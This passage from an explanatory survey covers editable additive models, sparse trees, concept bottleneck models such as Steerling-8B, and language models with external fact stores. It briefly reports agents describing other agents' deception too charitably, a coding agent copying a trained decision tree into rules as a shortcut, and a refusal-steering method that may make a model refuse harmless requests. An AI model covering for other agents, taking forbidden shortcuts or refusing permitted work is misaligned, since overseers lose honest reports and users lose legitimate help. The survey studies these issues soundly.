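Rudin prefers very short models, reasoning that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Caruana prefers additive models that keep every input, and advises against logistic regression in medicine because it can only fit straight lines, which cannot show that both a very slow and a very fast heartbeat are dangerous.

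An additive model calculates the log odds of an outcome as

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each x is an input, and each f with a single input is a *shape function*, the curve that gives that input's contribution. In practice, a shape function is a table. To make a prediction, the computer looks up one number for each input and adds these numbers to the constant. The total is the log odds, which the computer converts into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

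*InterpretML* (2019) introduced a widely used version, the *explainable boosting machine*. Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections. Suppose the computer starts by giving every patient a 10% risk of death. It then grows a small decision tree that can ask only about age, and finds that 15% of patients over 67 died. Raising their log odds by about 0.5 would fully correct their predictions, but the computer adds only a small fraction of this, perhaps a hundredth, to the age table. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, working on the errors that remain, and repeats the whole cycle many times.

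Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees that use age, for example, add up to a single age curve. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains, ordinary boosting instead chooses the best next split for each tree from all the inputs. Because the training steps are small, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and two related inputs divide the effect they share. With large steps, all of that effect would be assigned to whichever input came first.

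The effect of one input can depend on another. Among the pneumonia patients, cancer raised the risk more for the young than for the old. To capture such interactions, the computer keeps the finished curves fixed and ranks every pair of inputs by how well it would account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 1,035 possible pairs, and Caruana and colleagues kept ten. They also refitted the model on 100 random resamplings of the patients and drew the variation as error bars, which help a doctor judge whether a bump in a curve is real.

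### Changing a prediction by changing a curve

Suppose a model has a constant of −3.0, and a patient gets +1.2 for age, −0.6 for asthma and nothing from the other inputs. The log odds are −3.0 + 1.2 − 0.6 = −2.4, which is a risk of 8.3%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the log odds rise to −1.8 and the risk to 14.2%. Setting it to +0.6 would raise the risk to 23.1%.

This knowledge override adds the same amount to the log odds of every patient with asthma, but their risks rise by different amounts. For a younger patient whose age contributes −0.5, setting the term to zero raises the risk only from 1.6% to 2.9%. If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 10%, the edit changes the decision for the older patient but not for the younger one. A doctor who thinks all asthmatics should be admitted needs a separate rule.

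The choice between zero and +0.6 is a medical judgement that the hospital records cannot settle.

### Editing tools and their users

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit an additive model in a web browser without writing code. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, delete it, or make it rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone or for a chosen subgroup. It also records every edit, along with any reason the user gives, so that people can review or undo it.

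A physician on the team used the program to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children. The model's temperature curve peaked at 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F. This dip may have arisen because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and it could have made sick children look safer than they were.

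A straight line would have removed the bumps in the curve for breathing rate, but it would also have removed a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore chose the smallest change that made the curve rise steadily.

Some edits reflected value judgments rather than medical facts. The model predicted that risk fell at very low blood pressures, where the data included few patients and many readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

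The team also edited the pneumonia model with a physician's advice. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed a sudden rise in risk at age 87, and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. An overall score can hide an edit's effect on a small group. The last edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected 28 people in the sample, and the model then misclassified two of them, who had survived, as likely to die.

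Seven data scientists who used additive models at work tried editing a model of loan repayment with GAM Changer. They liked the tool but disagreed about what to edit. The model gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt, perhaps because many of them had little experience of repaying loans. Two participants raised the score, one because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

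These trials show that experts can edit a model and have reasons to. They did not follow patients or borrowers, so they give no evidence on whether the edits improved decisions.

### When another input carries the effect

Editing one curve doesn't change the others, which may contain part of the same effect. Many people with asthma also wheeze or have chronic lung disease, and the pneumonia model has inputs for both. Since boosting divides a shared effect between related inputs, some of the benefit of intensive care may be in the curve for lung disease and would remain there after the asthma curve was deleted.

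Dropping the asthma input and retraining can make matters worse. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.6 in the full model and wheezing contributes nothing. Suppose also that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the rest. A model trained without the asthma input will use wheezing as a substitute, with a contribution of roughly −0.6 × (0.50 − 0.05) = −0.27. Asthmatics who wheeze keep almost half of the reduction that the doctor wanted to remove, and patients who wheeze for other reasons get the same reduction.

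Caruana therefore recommends keeping a suspect input during training, so that the model becomes "as biased as it can be", and then deleting that input's curve. Other inputs then pick up less of the effect. At least two of the data scientists in the GAM Changer study worked in organisations that instead left out inputs whose curves looked wrong.

GAM Changer helps people look for related inputs. When a user selects part of a curve, the program lists the inputs on which the affected people differ most from everyone else. For the patients over 100, sex ranked near the top because most of them were women. The list does not show how much each input contributes to an unwanted effect, so the user still has to examine the other curves.

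People editing a model sometimes want it to account for an effect through a related input instead. One data scientist raised the score for people with little debt but expected the model to still account for their inexperience through other inputs, such as the number of accounts they had open.

### Short trees and rule lists

The pneumonia model's 56 terms are far more than anyone can keep in mind at once. A short decision tree or rule list is easier to take in as a whole. A tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a *leaf*, which gives the prediction. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. Rudin describes a list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin adds that companies have little reason to offer such a list, because nobody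 would pay per prediction for rules that fit on a card.

The usual way to grow a tree is to choose the best question at each point and never reconsider it. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) instead searches for the tree with the lowest value of

error + λ × number of leaves,

where error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 20% error scores 0.24. A tree with eight leaves and 17% error scores 0.25, so the smaller tree wins. An extra leaf is worth having only if it removes more than one percentage point of error. The person who sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

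The number of possible trees is enormous. A single column with 80 different ages allows 79 yes-or-no questions. But the penalty lets the computer rule out most trees without examining them. According to a bound in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), once the search has found a tree that scores 0.24, it can ignore every tree with more than 24 leaves, since their penalties alone would exceed that score. Many earlier methods limited the depth of the tree instead. But according to *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), nobody knows the best depth in advance, and a tree of a given depth can still have needless leaves.

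Short models are easy to read, but editing one may change fewer predictions than the editor expects. Suppose a rule list predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past offences, then for anyone else under 21, and predicts no arrest for the rest. If a court deletes the first rule, a 20-year-old with five offences still gets the same prediction, because the second rule now applies. The editor has to reread the later rules after every change, which gets harder as the list grows.

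### Learning rules from examples and written knowledge

The usual methods for fitting trees and additive models take a table with one row for each case and have no natural way to use a general statement such as "friends of smokers smoke". *Inductive logic programming* learns from examples together with *background knowledge*, which people write as logical definitions. It produces rules in the same form, so people can read and edit them alongside their own.

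Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, illustrate the method with three examples. The word "inductive" should give "e", "logic" should give "c", and "programming" should give "g". The background knowledge defines the *head* of a list as its first item, the *tail* as everything after that item, and an *empty* list as one with no items. From this, a system can learn a program with two rules, which look like this with descriptive names in place of single letters:

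```
answer(Word, Letter) :- tail(Word, Rest), empty(Rest), head(Word, Letter).
answer(Word, Letter) :- tail(Word, Rest), answer(Rest, Letter).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". Under the first rule, the answer for a one-letter word is that letter. Under the second, the answer for a longer word is the answer for its tail, which is the word without its first letter. Given "logic", the program removes "l", "o", "g" and "i" in turn, leaving "c". The program, learned from three examples, finds the last letter of a word of any length.

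A system that learns programs has to search through a vast number of them. One such system, Popper, proposes a program, tests it on the examples and uses any failure to rule out other programs. If a program accepts an example that it should reject, every more general program will accept it too, so Popper can eliminate them all at once.

The method suits fields where people have already written down much of their knowledge. *XAI-LAW* (2026), for example, uses it in a tool for modelling, explaining and learning legal decisions. But Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that good background knowledge can be difficult and expensive to obtain. Too many irrelevant definitions also make learning worse, so adding every available definition doesn't solve the problem.

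Some systems invent intermediate concepts but cannot give them meaningful names. Muggleton and colleagues show a program that defines "grandparent" using a relation labelled p1, leaving the reader to work out that p1 means "parent". In their trials, relations without meaningful names affected how well people understood a program.

### Where readable models reach their limits

A model in a readable form can still be too large to check. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have over a million leaves. A person can follow one case through its twenty questions, so each output is readable, but nobody could check the whole tree before use. Weld and Bansal note that the number of charts in an additive model can grow with the square of the number of inputs, because each pair of inputs can have its own chart. A model with 300 inputs has 300 charts for single inputs and 44,850 possible charts for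 pairs.

A small model may still make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses explainable boosting machines, cautions that specialists who can see all of a model's terms may be unable to justify them.

Images and text are harder still, because they don't come with readable inputs. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels wide and high, is 150,528 numbers. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be easy to read but meaningless, since the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. Belle says that, in general, a model's inputs need to match the terms in which its user thinks. When Weld and Bansal wrote in 2018, readable models performed far worse than neural networks on images, sound and text.

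### Readable models written by language models

Language models can now supply some of the missing inputs. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), a language model writes short code functions that each turn an item, such as an image or a text, into a number. For customer complaints, one function might count the phrases used to request a refund. A decision tree then makes predictions from these numbers. People can read both the functions and the tree, though a function that relies on a large software library may be hard to understand fully.

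*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes all the rules. CLIPPER samples up to 100 training examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly, and prompts the language model for one new rule, written as a short program. It then tests the rule on all the training data.

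Each example has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the rule applies to positive examples with a total weight of 0.20 and to negative examples with a total weight of 0.05. CLIPPER gives the rule a score of half the natural logarithm of 0.20/0.05, or about 0.69. It then halves the weights of those positive examples, doubles the weights of the negative ones, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again, so that the examples this rule got wrong count for more when the next rule is learned. The finished model no longer needs the language model. To classify a new case, it adds a constant to the total score of the rules that apply, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

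CLIPPER's models are short, typically with about 5 to 14 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the size of the training set. It was compared with SLIPPER, an older program that uses the same loop but finds its rules by a conventional search. On ordinary tables of data, with 1,200 training cases and at most 100 shown at a time, CLIPPER's error rate was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. SLIPPER did slightly better than CLIPPER when it could search a full set of 2,000 cases. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. With 750 training examples, its error rate on spam messages and reviews was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER.

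Part of the advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, the average error on tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. This knowledge, which nobody has written down for the task, can make a rule more accurate, but it can also introduce a mistake that is absent from the data, so people still need to check the rules.

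These experiments answer part of the objection about text. They compare CLIPPER with other readable models, not with the best neural networks, so they do not show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing rules. They also include no photographs.

Readable rules can be useful even when a language model could do the whole job. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns for sorting messages. They didn't have the agents sort the messages directly because they had found that agents tended to describe other agents' deception too charitably. A person can check a text pattern for this bias.

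However, people can't tell from readable code how it was written. Kumar and colleagues also asked general-purpose coding agents to study the data and write rules themselves. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed standard machine-learning software. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's questions into if-then rules. After the researchers explicitly forbade such shortcuts, the agent's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

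A hospital could check a copied rule as easily as any other. But a doctor might wrongly assume that the rule came from medical reasoning, when the language model had only copied a pattern from the data. As with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the doctor would still need to find the medical reason for the rule before deciding when to make an exception.

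## Making a neural network predict through named concepts

Readable models need readable inputs, which photographs and pages of text don't provide. A neural network can produce them. For example, it can turn a photograph of a bird into values for named concepts, such as a red wing or a hooked beak, and a simpler model then predicts the species from those values. Supporters want to keep a deep network's ability to process raw data while giving people a layer they can read and adjust.

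Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 as the *concept bottleneck model* and used it for classification. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues extended it to networks that generate new material. The largest version so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026.

### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck predicts in two stages. A network maps the input to a list of concept values, usually between 0 and 1, and a second model maps those values to the output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the second stage in the original version is a weighted sum, so a person can read how much each concept affects the output.

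Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the final answer, and it reduces two measures of error, called losses, at the same time. The *concept loss* compares the concept values with their labels. If a bird has a red wing and the network gives that concept a value of 0.2, the usual penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a value of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.1. The *prediction loss* penalises wrong answers about the species. Without the concept loss, training would not tie the values in the middle layer to the concepts they are named after.

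Suppose the second stage scores the species "red-winged blackbird" as

−3 + 4 × (red wing) + 2 × (black body) − 2 × (hooked beak).

For a photograph taken in shade, the network gives these concepts values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The score is −3 + 0.8 + 1.8 − 0.2 = −0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 35%. A birdwatcher sees the red on the wing and changes the first value to 1. The computer reruns only the second stage, which raises the score to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

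This *intervention* is a decision override, made one step before the output. The network will misread the next shaded photograph in the same way. The birdwatcher could make a knowledge override by changing the weight of 4, which would affect every later bird, but only retraining can teach the network to recognise red in the shade.

### When a concept carries more than its name

In 2021 researchers showed that concept values often contain information beyond what their names describe, which is called *concept leakage*. Suppose two species have red wings, so the correct value of "red wings" is 1 for both. The network gives one species 0.81 and the other 0.87, and the second stage learns to use the difference to tell them apart. If a person corrects both values to 1, the difference disappears and the prediction gets worse. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), human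 corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy because they contain only what the concept is supposed to mean.

Leakage is related to the reasoning shortcuts that affect systems with written rules, but a model with leakage can still predict the concept correctly. Researchers measure leakage in several ways. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* counts as leakage any accuracy above the best that the true concepts would allow. If two equally common species share every listed concept, no model that uses only those concepts can do better than 50% at telling them apart, so a model that scores 90% has 40 percentage points of leakage.

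Another test scrambles the concepts so that their names no longer match the images. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, or 10% with ten classes. On tests of this kind, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no leakage in its new design but strong leakage in an older one, whose second stage extracts information about the classes from the exact concept values.

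A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based model scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so its concepts are less likely to leak, and correcting them may have little effect on the answer.

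The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the second stage, so that 0.81 and 0.87 both become 1. Other designs instead represent each concept by a long list of numbers, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these designs may therefore be harder to interpret than the original.

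### Whether leakage can be harmless

People can rarely list every concept that matters, so a model with a strict bottleneck usually has to predict without some useful information. Many designs therefore add an unlabelled channel to carry what the named concepts leave out.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that such extra information can be harmless if the model retains everything in the input that helps with the task, and if the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own part of the model. People should then be able to correct a concept without disturbing the rest.

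However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can still do any amount of damage when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely. This happens because of how the second stage combines the named and unlabelled parts. Suppose the network gets wing colour wrong in photographs taken at dusk, and the unlabelled channel encodes that it is dusk. The second stage may learn to reverse the wing-colour value in those photographs. It then produces the right answer from the wrong value, so correcting the value makes the answer wrong.

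Verghese and colleagues also measured the problem on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained models with an unlabelled channel on each set, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Some models had extra training to predict well once all 50 concepts were correct. These models usually predicted better after the last correction than with no corrections, but in 91.2% of the orders they predicted worse at some point. This matters because a busy person will correct only a few concepts.

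The proposed remedy simulates corrections during training and penalises the model whenever one more correction increases its error. This reduced the share of correction orders in which correct information made the model worse at some stage, but only to 51.4%. It cut the average worst harm, which was already small, by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The more the named concepts left out, the more often correct information made the model worse.

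### Building 33,000 concepts for text

A language model can write about almost anything, so it needs more than the few hundred concepts that may be enough for identifying birds. Guide Labs therefore built a concept library called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, with about 10 to 15 free-form tags per passage, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named the remaining clusters. The final library has 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics, with about 80 that describe tone.

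A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages with these concepts. A language model rated how relevant its labels were to new passages on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present. The average was 2.94, so Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels that often fit the text only loosely.

### How Steerling-8B splits a score

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several steps. For each blank, the network computes a list of numbers, h, and an output layer uses h to give every possible token a score called a *logit*. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

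Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before the output layer. It splits h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual.

The known part covers the 33,732 Atlas concepts. Each concept has an *activation*, a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it is present, and an *embedding*, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. The known part is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part works the same way but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting both parts.

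Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's logit splits exactly in the same way. A concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed number that measures how strongly its embedding favours the token. Suppose the model is completing "The landlord must return the …", with only three active concepts. All of the numbers here are invented:

| Part | Activation | Contribution to "deposit" | Contribution to "keys" |
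|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (known) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
| Banking (known) | 0.4 | 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 | 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 |
| Unlabelled concept (unknown) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 |
| Residual | | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Logit | | 4.5 | 3.7 |

If these were the only two possible tokens, "deposit" would have a probability of 69%. Setting the banking activation to zero changes the logits to 3.7 and 3.9, and the probability of "deposit" falls to 45%. Doubling the activation instead raises the probability to 86%. Neither edit requires retraining.

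The first edit also raised the score of "keys", because the banking concept had been lowering it. Guide Labs saw the same side effect when subtracting a concept for publishing made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Its suppression method therefore lowers the scores of only the tokens that a concept raises.

Steerling-8B provides two other kinds of attribution. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output by comparing that word with a blank, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. The other retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs cautions that this resemblance does not show that a passage caused the output.

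### How training gives the concepts their meaning

Atlas labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Another loss trains the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones miss, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

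To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept activations with the Atlas labels during training. An overwritten activation cannot carry extra information. Guide Labs lowered the replacement rate from 100% to 50% in the main training run, then to zero over a shorter second stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. By the end, only the concept loss kept the known activations consistent with their stated meaning.

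### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model *inherently interpretable* if its training produces concepts that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: a concept's stated contribution predicts, within a chosen tolerance, how the output will change if someone alters that concept.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for such alterations.
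4. Interpretation: each concept's description accurately says what its value encodes.
5. Coverage: the concepts account for at least a chosen share of each prediction, and the model reports the rest.

Leakage violates the interpretation condition. If a concept called "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution may still predict exactly what happens when someone changes the concept, but the name will mislead them.

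The concept layer meets the nativeness and agreement conditions by arithmetic, but this is a limited guarantee. The residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random. Guide Labs acknowledges that a split dominated by its residual would be exact but uninformative. The guarantee also begins only at the concept layer, so how the network arrives at an activation of 0.9 for tenancy law is as opaque as in any other network.

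### Steering the model

Guide Labs pushes text towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding several layers before the network's output. The effect then passes through the opaque part of the model, so people can't calculate it from a table like the one above.

Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two average scores and is low if either is low.

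| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but made the text worse. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs concluded that the model had never been trained on such alterations, which means it failed the validity condition.

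The second stage of training therefore included short periods of practice. These added a concept's embedding at words that express the concept, and rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring its characteristic words. In a smaller comparison, adding this practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged. The final model's steering score is still no better than a simple prompt's score before the second stage.

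*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The two tests used different set-ups, so their scores aren't comparable, but both showed the same trade-off.

In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concept edits reduced the share of prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects that drew harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs got a worse result when it trained a different model on 10,000 corrected examples. However, one of the editing methods copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. This could make a model refuse almost anything, and a test on harmful prompts alone can't measure how many harmless requests it would refuse.

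### Do people recognise the concepts?

Since a language model named the Atlas concepts, some names might sound sensible but describe nothing that people would recognise. Guide Labs tested this in two phases. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. For example, if "landlord" made up 1% of the words in passages about tenancy law but 0.01% of all words, it would rank high on the list because it was 100 times as common in those passages.

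In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists, named each one and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 responses, they rated the list as recognisable in 55%, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them, so the raters were not giving high scores to every plausible name.

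This is good evidence that the naming method works, though Guide Labs notes that it doesn't validate every concept. It also concerns words in the training text, not what happens inside Steerling-8B, so a name can fit those words perfectly while the model's activation for that concept also encodes something else. In the closest check on the model itself, a language model rated how well the tokens each concept favours match the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

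### Do the named concepts drive the output?

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions. The network might learn to report the right topics in the known part while doing its real work elsewhere.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) addresses this kind of worry with measurements. More than 84% of the contribution to each token came through the concept layer rather than the residual; the later technical report gives 87.6%. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model also detected known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962.

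A model could recognise topics well without using them, so the detection score does not settle the objection. The 84% figure is more relevant, but it includes both known and unknown concepts. In the invented example, the same formula gives the concept layer 76% of the contribution to "keys", with 43 points from the two named concepts and 32 from the unlabelled one. In a real case, the model can use up to 128 unknown concepts for a token but only 32 known ones.

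People can try to name the unknown concepts afterwards by looking at the tokens they make more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling and another for typing errors. But the unknown concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own numbers, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts. Names added afterwards are also post-hoc explanations, which the concept layer was meant to make unnecessary.

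The residual may matter more than the benchmark test suggests. Guide Labs compared training with and without a residual, and kept the residual because the model performed worse without it. The steering results don't show how much the residual matters either, because the model was trained to respond to added concepts. They show that people can influence the output through a concept, but not that the concept was driving the output before anyone intervened.

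A more decisive test would remove the unknown part and the residual, then measure how well the model predicts text from its known concepts alone. The model would first need some training without those parts, because otherwise it might do badly just from unfamiliarity. The testers would then repeat the measurement with the known activations replaced by labels that people had checked. Good predictions in both cases would show that the model relies mainly on the named concepts and that their names are accurate. If the model did well only with its own activations, they would contain leaked information. If it did badly in both cases, it would normally be relying mostly on the unlabelled parts.

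Even a good result would leave people unable to correct most of the model's factual errors. Someone can use the concept layer to make Steerling-8B write less about tenancy law. But if the model wrongly writes that landlords have 90 days to return a deposit, that claim cannot be corrected on its own, because the layer has no concept for it. Suppressing the whole topic would remove true statements along with the false one.

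## Keeping facts in a store outside the network

Supporters of a fourth view want language models to keep facts in a store that people can read and change, and to use the weights for language and reasoning. A wrong claim about how long landlords have to return a deposit would then be as easy to fix as an entry in a database.

### Searching first, then writing

The usual way to connect a language model to a store is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues described in 2020. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built a basic version for comparison in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). It retrieves four 100-word passages from Wikipedia, chosen by the words they share with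 the question.

RAG works with almost any language model, and people can update the documents without retraining anything. But the network's weights still contain *parametric knowledge*, the facts it absorbed in training. Suppose the law on deposits changes and an official corrects the relevant page from 90 days to 30. A model trained on the old figure may still write 90 if the search misses the page, and sometimes even when the page is in the prompt. Deleting the page would not remove the fact from the weights either. Inspecting and correcting the documents therefore covers only some of the facts the system uses.

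### Training a network to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start, using a design they now call a *limited memory language model* (LMLM). They illustrate it with a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name. The general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces helps with many other sentences, so it belongs in the weights. The particular date, place and name help with very few, and a network needs to see such details many times to memorise them, so an LMLM looks them up in the external store.

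The first step is to mark these facts in the training text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, marked up a small sample of passages, writing each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". Because GPT-4o could see the whole passage, it sometimes wrote lookups that relied on later text, which a model writing from left to right would not have seen. To remove these, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a second model on the sample and discarded the lookups whose wording it predicted least accurately. They then trained a third model on the remaining examples and used it to mark up the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

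In the training text, each lookup comes just before the fact it returns:

| Part of the text | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Query | Napoleon, birth date | Yes |
| Returned value | August 15, 1769 | No |
| Original text | August 15, 1769 | Yes |

In ordinary training, the computer penalises the network for every token it predicts badly. Here the loss leaves out the returned values:

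L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every token xₜ that is not part of a returned value.

θ stands for the network's weights, and p_θ is the probability that the network gives to a token after reading everything before it. The sum also omits the marker that closes each lookup, because software adds that marker automatically.

To see why this discourages memorising, suppose the date is a single token and a half-trained network gives it a probability of 0.001 after "Napoleon was born on". In ordinary training the penalty would be −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and training would reduce it by adjusting the weights until they linked Napoleon to that date. In LMLM training, the first copy of the date carries no penalty. The second copy does, but by then the date is already in the text. A network that has learned to copy returned values might give it a probability of 0.95, for a penalty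 of about 0.05. Memorising the date would reduce the penalty very little further, so the network improves mainly by writing the right query at the right moment and copying the reply.

The trained model writes text until it produces the marker that opens a lookup, then writes a query. Software finds the stored entity and relation whose wording is most similar to the query and inserts their value. If nothing is similar enough, it inserts "unknown".

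Some facts stay in the weights. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database, their largest LMLM's score at completing factual statements fell from 58.1% to 38.5%. An ordinary network trained on the same text scored 52.0%, so the LMLM's weights evidently held fewer facts. It still completed more than a third of the statements correctly, either from memory or by guessing from the wording.

### A query made of numbers

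An LMLM's queries are readable, but they have to match the database's wording. The 54.6 million facts use 8.5 million relation names, about one for every six facts. A query for "date of birth" has to reach an entry filed under "birth date". Many facts also do not fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A stored value can be any short piece of text, and the query is the network's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it has computed at that point in the text. Each entry contains a key (another list of numbers), the value that a lookup returns, and a link to the document the value came from.

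To prepare the training text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents and wrote a question for each fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Two smaller models learned from these examples and processed the rest of the text, one marking facts and the other writing questions. The fact-marking model can only select words already in a document, so it cannot add an invented fact to the store.

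Training uses the masked loss again, together with a second loss that teaches the network to find the right entry. Let f be the hidden state where a lookup begins and q the hidden state at the end of the matching question. The computer scales both to length 1, so their product f·q is 1 if they point in the same direction and smaller the more they diverge. If q₁, q₂ and so on are all the questions in the current batch, including the matching one, the retrieval loss for f is

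−ln [e^(f·q/0.07) / (e^(f·q₁/0.07) + e^(f·q₂/0.07) + …)].

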